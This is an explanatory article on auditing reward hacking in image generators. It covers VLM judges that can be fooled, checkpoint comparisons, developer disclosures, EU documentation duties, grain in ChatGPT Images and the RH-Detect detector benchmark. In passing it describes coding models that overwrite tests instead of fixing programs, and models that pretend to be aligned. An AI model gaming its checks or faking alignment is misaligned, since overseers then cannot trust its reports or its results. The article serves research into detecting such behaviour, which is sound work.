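*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that altering an image could inflate the scores given by all eight judges tested, and that larger models were not reliably harder to fool.

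On current evidence, a developer can reasonably use a judge to find missing objects and errors in counting small numbers of objects in ordinary images. The case for using one to assess anatomy, positions in selected images, or faults that the prompt doesn't mention is much weaker.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would train copies of one generator against different scores, including a VLM judge, and compare people with new judges throughout each run. It could work as follows:

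1. Start from one frozen base model and tune separate copies on a preference score, an object detector and a VLM judge. Continue each run well past the point where people begin to see damage.
2. Save versions at regular intervals. From each, keep one random image per prompt and one that a picker chose from 16.
3. Have several people mark the faults in each image and where they are, without knowing which version made it.
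4. Give the same images to judges from different families that played no part in the training or picking. Fix their questions and thresholds in advance, using images from the base model only.
5. For each type of fault, measure how often each judge misses it in images from the base model, from each tuned version and from the picker.

It is important to report results separately for each type of failure. *FineGRAIN* (2025) does this when comparing VLM judges with people across 27 types, from wrong counts to human bodies in motion, and gives the judge a specific question for each one. The new experiment would do the same with images from generators optimised against a judge.

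Researchers would need about 200 faulty images from each source to detect a rise in missed faults from 10% to 20%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If a quarter of the images had a fault, they would have to label about 800 per source, roughly the size of the first human check in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*.

If the new judges missed faults about as often in the late versions as in the base model, and their scores began to fall when people's did, developers could safely leave most of the checking to them, and the case for repairing the score would be much stronger. If the judges missed more faults as training went on, and the same ones as the judge used in training, people would have to keep checking the images themselves. The result could well differ by fault. Judges might reliably catch missing objects throughout training but become unreliable on hands after a few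 hundred steps, in which case reviewers could spend their time checking hands.

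## What an audit can establish with and without access to training

Saying that a generator has hacked its reward involves three claims: that the images have a fault, that post-training caused it, and that a particular reward caused it. Outsiders can often establish the first claim from the images alone, for example by spotting badly drawn hands. They can seldom establish the other two without the developer's help, because the evidence is in earlier versions of the generator and in its training records.

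### What each claim requires

To show that the images have a fault, an auditor needs prompts chosen in advance, a written definition of the fault, and enough images to estimate how common it is. Unlike extra fingers, which are a fault in almost any portrait, strong colour is a fault only if the prompt called for something plainer, so to judge it the auditor also needs a standard of comparison, such as photographs of the same subjects.

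To show that post-training caused the fault, the auditor has to compare the finished generator with a copy saved before post-training. An older product from the same company isn't an adequate substitute, because the company may also have changed the training images, the architecture or the decoder (the part that turns a generator's compressed numbers into pixels).

Comparing a model with the right copy still doesn't show which stage of post-training caused a difference, because there are usually several. Lee and colleagues put Krea 2 through fine-tuning on hand-picked images, two rounds of preference optimisation, reinforcement learning with four rewards, and an optional stage that trains the generator to work in fewer steps.

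Their account of preference optimisation shows how easily an auditor could blame the wrong stage. Given two images, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods widen the gap between the generator's likelihood of making the preferred one and its likelihood of making the other. Suppose both images start with a log-likelihood of −100. If training moves the preferred image to −110 and the other to −125, the gap grows from 0 to 15. This is a success by the method's measure, even though the generator is now less likely to make either image.

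Lee and colleagues saw this with several mixtures of preference data. The generator drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and late in the stage its images developed high-frequency artifacts (faults in the finest detail). The team changed the training loss to reduce the drift. Post-training had caused the artifacts, but an auditor who found them in a finished generator and blamed its aesthetic reward model would be wrong.

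The claim that a particular reward caused a fault requires the most evidence. The auditor has to show that the reward gives higher scores to images with the fault, and that training without that reward produces less of it.

All three claims can be true without any reward hacking. If a developer wanted vivid colour, rewarded it, and got images that users liked better, the reward worked as intended. Reward hacking also requires that the images got worse in the respect the score was supposed to measure.

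### What each level of access permits

Each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it permits | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | Count faults over many prompts; compare with photographs or other generators; measure variety across sets of images | Whether the fault is older than post-training, and which part of the product produced it |
| Model weights | Fix the random seed; turn off prompt rewriting and watermarking; change the generation settings; test the decoder alone | How the generator behaved before post-training |
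| Frozen base model | Compare both versions on the same prompts; estimate what tuning favoured overall | Which stage or reward made the difference |
| Reward models and logs | Score matched pairs that differ only in the fault; follow fault counts, rewards and held-out scores through training | Whether the fault would have appeared without that reward |
| Ability to retrain | Repeat the run with one reward removed or replaced | Effects that appear only at full scale, if the repeat is smaller |

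With the tuned and base models together, an auditor can in principle work backwards to what the tuning favoured. If p(x) and q(x) are the tuned and base models' probabilities of making an image x, rearranging the formula for the optimum of the usual training objective gives

r(x) = β · log(p(x) / q(x)) + a constant for the prompt

Suppose tuning makes a vivid version of a scene three times as likely and doesn't change the likelihood of a muted version. The implied reward for the vivid version is then β · log 3, or about 1.1β, higher than for the muted one.

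*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces a method for recovering a relative reward by comparing two diffusion models. The experiments were mostly in simulated environments, so the method may not work on a commercial image generator.

Even a perfect version of this method would recover only the combined effect of all the changes made between the two models. Fine-tuning on vivid photographs could triple the probability of the vivid scene, just as a reward could. The calculation also can't separate the effects of four rewards used at the same time.

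### Over-saturated colour at every level

Over-saturated colour makes a good test case because it is easy to measure and has many possible causes. A common measure for one pixel is

S = (max − min) / max

where max and min are the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values. A pixel with red 200, green 150 and blue 100 has a saturation of 0.5. Any grey has 0, and pure red has 1. The figures in the rest of this example are invented.

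An auditor who can see only the images chooses 500 prompts for everyday photographs, such as "a kitchen on a cloudy morning". The generator's images have an average colour saturation of 0.55, compared with 0.40 for photographs of the same subjects. Blind raters call the colours unnatural in 30% of the generated images and 4% of the photographs. These results establish the fault but not its cause. The service may be adding a hidden "vibrant" to every prompt, or the generator may have learned from heavily edited photographs.

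With the model weights, the auditor can test some of these possibilities. Turning off the prompt rewriter lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.53. Then lowering the guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more strongly and can exaggerate colour, brings it to 0.50. Real photographs average 0.40 both before and after passing through the encoder and decoder, so the decoder is probably not responsible. The two changes remove a third of the excess over real photographs, and the rest seems to come from the generator itself.

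The next step is to run earlier versions of the generator on the same prompts with the same settings.

| Version | Average saturation |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.56 |
| After fine-tuning on hand-picked images | 0.42 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.43 |
| After reinforcement learning (the released model) | 0.50 |

An auditor who received only the first version as a frozen base would find that later training lowered saturation overall, from 0.56 to 0.50, but would miss a rise of 0.07 in the last stage. This pattern is realistic. Lee and colleagues report that high saturation was prevalent in Krea 2's earlier checkpoints and that fine-tuning on hand-picked images helped to correct it. They count post-training as starting after that fine-tuning. A developer who uses their definition and an auditor who counts the fine-tuning as part of post-training could therefore both compare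 the release with "the model before post-training" and get opposite answers.

With access to the reward models, the auditor can copy 200 finished images with only the colour strengthened, then score both versions. The aesthetic reward is higher for the vivid copy in 170 of the 200 pairs, while each of the other three rewards is higher for it in about half. In the training logs, saturation and the aesthetic score both start to rise at step 300, and a held-out score levels off at step 500.

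The aesthetic reward now seems to be what taught the generator to use strong colour, but the evidence is still indirect. For example, the generator may have learned to draw more sunsets because the reward favoured sunsets, and strong colour came with them. The edited pairs would miss this because they test only colour.

Retraining is the most direct test. The auditor starts from the version of the model saved after preference optimisation and runs the last stage three times with all four rewards and three times without the aesthetic one. The runs with all four rewards end at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the others at 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45. Removing the aesthetic reward eliminates most of the rise, and the 0.06 gap between the group averages is three times the range within each group.

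If saturation had stayed at 0.50, the result would have been harder to interpret, because two rewards might each be strong enough to produce vivid colour alone, and removing either one would then change little. Testing every combination of four rewards takes 16 runs, or 48 if each is run three times. Few developers would pay for that with a large generator.

The auditor still has to ask people which images are better. If blind raters prefer the images from the runs without the aesthetic reward, but the aesthetic reward scores those images lower, the runs with the reward show reward hacking. If the raters prefer the vivid images from the runs with the reward, the developer has a house style that some people dislike.

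### What developers disclose

Companies differ greatly in how much of this evidence they publish. Lee and colleagues name Krea 2's four rewards and describe the hack they met when they optimised only for aesthetics and prompt-following. Their aesthetic reward scores each image separately, though they also tried a vision-language model that compares two images. They also report removing prompts from reinforcement learning, or using them less, when the prompts were too easy, consistently too hard, or gave images with nearly equal scores. Knowing this would help an auditor decide where to look, because training had less chance to correct faults on prompts it seldom used.

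Krea's report still lacks most of what an audit would need. It gives no weights for the four rewards, no score curves and no fault counts from before and after the artifact reward was added. An outsider can use the report to form a good hypothesis about Krea 2 but can't check Krea's explanation.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the image generator released in September 2026, is mainly about safety. One paragraph covers the training data, which came from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Most of the rest covers the filters that block harmful requests and images, tests of those filters, and ways to identify AI-generated images. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden images, the system would have shown a forbidden image 1.09% of the time with the Sunburst version of the model and 1.64% of the time with Images 2.0. The difference was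 not statistically significant.

The card doesn't describe any reward or preference tuning. The material from users and trainers might include votes on images, but OpenAI doesn't say so. System cards usually report on safety, so the omission isn't a sign of a hidden problem. But an auditor can't test the third claim, because nobody outside the company knows whether any rewards were used, or which ones.

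Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a model card from February, gives more detail on how people judged the images. Raters compared pictures side by side, and the company turned their choices into ratings with margins of error. For visual quality, the model scored 1,129 and its predecessor Nano Banana 929. The card also lists weaknesses, including blurry small text and confusion between left and right.

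For training data, the card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying language model. It mentions "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" once, in a list of safety measures, without naming a reward. The critic is probably an automatic judge, but the phrase doesn't reveal what it judged or whether it affected picture quality. The company lists an automatic check of style diversity among its methods. That check would be relevant to diversity collapse, but the results tables have no row for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* likewise refers readers to its base model's card for training data.

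This difference between companies is fairly general. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 well-known image generators to find out which were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a term they also apply to DPO. They couldn't tell for four of them: Google's Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2. Every surveyed model with a public technical report from August 2025 or later was trained with it. The four unknown cases probably were too, but that is an inference from what their competitors do.

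### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document training, but mostly for regulators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI models, a text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Its provider must keep technical documentation that covers the training process and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The FAQ doesn't mention rewards and describes no requirement for providers to publish them.

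The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may not have to keep the technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

A company that tunes someone else's generator will usually be exempt from the duty too, because it becomes a provider only if the tuning takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^23 operations and the company uses 10^22 to optimise it against a preference score, the tuning takes about 3% of the original compute, far below the threshold. That much training could still cause every fault that an auditor of reward hacking would look for.

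The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the FAQ covers only EU law, so a stricter duty could exist elsewhere. In the EU, a regulator could ask how a company trained its image generator, but the duties the Commission describes give researchers, journalists and customers no corresponding right.

### The grain in ChatGPT Images

ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 are a case in which outsiders can see a fault but can't trace it. OpenAI released version 2.0 on April 21, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that within 12 hours it led the Image Arena leaderboard with 1,512 points, 242 more than Google's Nano Banana 2. On the usual scale, a 242-point lead means voters would prefer version 2.0's image to Nano Banana 2's about 80% of the time.

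In the OpenAI forum thread *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, one user reported that noise patterns grew from one image to the next within a session and ruined the pictures after three to five images. The user concluded that the service was reusing data from earlier images, and later reported that OpenAI had fixed the problem within days. Another user still saw noise build up over a conversation, and several saw grain or a pattern of small squares in the first image of a new conversation.

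Similar complaints followed the release of version 2.5. OpenAI promised sharper details, richer textures, and repeated edits without a loss of quality in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). For TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’*, Eric Hal Schwartz tried four prompts and asked for smooth gradients without visual noise. He found fine grain in all four pictures, for example in the grey studio backdrop behind a mug and the twilight sky behind an owl. He also praised the owl's feathers and the realism of two friends on a rooftop.

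The votes and the complaints don't contradict each other. Voters judge the whole picture, and Images 2.0 was reportedly much better at text and layout than earlier models. Fine grain also tends to disappear when a website shrinks an image. If the arena requested each picture separately, voters may never have seen the reuse problem. The lead shows that most voters preferred the pictures, but it doesn't rule out these flaws.

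Several explanations fit at least some of the reports.

| Possible cause | Why it is plausible | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Krea's preference stage produced high-frequency artifacts; a score or a voter might also mistake grain for detail | Compare versions from before and after each tuning stage |
| Image decoding | A decoder can leave a regular pattern or lose fine detail | Pass clean photographs through the decoder alone |
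| Watermarking | OpenAI puts an invisible signal into the image itself | Make the same image with and without the watermark |
| Reuse of earlier images | Users saw noise grow within a session | Start a new session for every image |
| Imitation of camera grain | Many training photographs contain grain | Compare photographic prompts with flat illustrations |

Users can run only the last two tests. They have already tried the fourth, and grain still appeared in first images, so the reuse problem can explain why the noise grew but not why all of it was there. A forum user also saw square patterns in a non-photographic graphic, which is some evidence that camera grain isn't the whole explanation.

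The watermark is harder to rule out as a cause of grain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes that version's watermark as imperceptible and specific to the content of each image. Version 2.5 uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. An imperceptible watermark shouldn't cause visible grain, but only a comparison with unmarked images could confirm this. Outsiders have no unmarked images to compare because OpenAI adds SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface.

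An outsider could narrow the list a little by requesting 100 plain grey images and averaging them. Averaging n images divides random grain by √n, so grain with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels would shrink to 0.4. A faint pattern of 2 levels that always appears in the same place would stay at 2. Finding such a pattern would point towards the decoder or some other fixed step. Its absence wouldn't rule out the watermark, which can differ between images.

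The decoding explanation is also difficult to assess because OpenAI hasn't explained how the generator works. The company declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mixture, The Next Web reported. The decoder can matter. At Krea, Lee and colleagues rejected one autoencoder, the part that compresses and rebuilds images, because its errors put a hard limit on fine detail.

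The complaints and Schwartz's tests support the first claim, that some images have a fault, although neither gives a reliable estimate of how often this happens. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared the released generator with its base model or knows whether a reward favoured grain. None of this evidence shows reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause either. It doesn't distinguish between the explanations, and more than one could be true.

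The question may also become harder to investigate as OpenAI releases new versions. According to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. If the grain disappears in a later version, outsiders won't know which of many changes removed it.

### No written reasoning to inspect

Researchers who look for reward hacking in language models can often read what the model wrote before its answer. A coding model might write that it will change a test instead of fixing the program, and researchers can then see in the log that it did. An ordinary image generator produces intermediate stages, such as half-denoised images, but no written explanation of why it chose orange over grey.

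Some image products produce written reasoning. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 plans a picture and can search the web before the generator starts. One forum user read in the thinking notes that the system had looked up reference paintings, and suspected that those references had introduced the noise. The notes are a useful clue about the steps the product took, but they come from the planning stage and don't show how the generator produced each patch of sky.

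The best recent collection for testing reward-hacking detectors doesn't cover image generation either. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets of text, code and software-agent logs into a benchmark of 92,761 rows, released in October. Of these rows, 66,760 are multiple-choice, 24,528 have open-ended answers, and 1,473 are protected rows about models that pretend to be aligned.

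Quan and colleagues tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hacking example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector reached 0.962. The detectors relied surprisingly little on written reasoning. On a set of 800 examples, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of one strong detector, Qwen Flash, from 0.977 to 0.950, while showing it only the reasoning gave 0.645. Removing the reasoning improved the performance of a smaller detector.

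A finished picture contains neither the reward nor a record of what training did to raise it, and this is a bigger problem for an auditor than the lack of written reasoning. In RH-Detect, the text that remains without the reasoning often includes the task, the test and the action that defeated the test.

The detectors also failed to transfer between formats. A small language model trained on the open-ended examples scored 0.997 on new open-ended examples but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, slightly worse than guessing. There is little reason to expect a detector that fails on a different text format to work on images.

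Each row in an image version of RH-Detect would need sets of images from before and after a training run, the reward, and the result of a rerun without that reward. This is because a single picture can't show reward hacking the way a single transcript can show a model overwriting a test. Researchers who train open generators could make such rows, since they control every stage of training.

### The records that would make an audit possible

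Most of the missing evidence exists at some point during training, and a developer only has to keep it. An auditor would need these records:

1. Copies of the generator from the start and end of every stage, including pretraining and any final stage that reduces the number of generation steps. These allow the auditor to find the stage in which a fault first became common.
2. The exact reward models, with the questions put to any automatic judge, the weight of each reward, and the date of every change. A developer who replaces a reward halfway through a run and keeps only the new one has lost the evidence about the first half.
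3. Curves for each reward separately and for the held-out scores, with images from the same prompts and random seeds at regular intervals. A combined score can rise while one of its parts falls.
4. The preference pairs, the instructions to the raters, and a record of where each pair came from and which ones the developer filtered out. As Duan and colleagues found, someone can tamper with preference data without making the changes obvious to a person who looks at it.
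5. The prompts used in tuning, including those that the developer removed, and the code and settings needed to repeat a stage.
6. A description of everything between the user and the generator, such as prompt rewriting, safety filters, watermarking and image compression, with a way to switch each part off for testing.

A developer doesn't have to publish all of this. It could let an auditor submit images to the reward models, request pictures from saved versions and order a few reruns, all on the developer's machines. The auditor would then have to trust the developer to run the right versions. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file on the day it saves it, so that the auditor could detect a later substitution. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the file does.

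An auditor can save work and computing time by using these records in the right order. Comparing saved versions takes only image generation and some human judgement, and it may show that a fault was there before any reward was used. Scoring matched pairs also takes little work. Reruns take far more, so they make sense only for a fault that appeared during a rewarded stage and that has been shown to raise one of the reward scores. For the grain in ChatGPT Images, an even easier first test would be for OpenAI to make the same hundred pictures with the watermark on and off.
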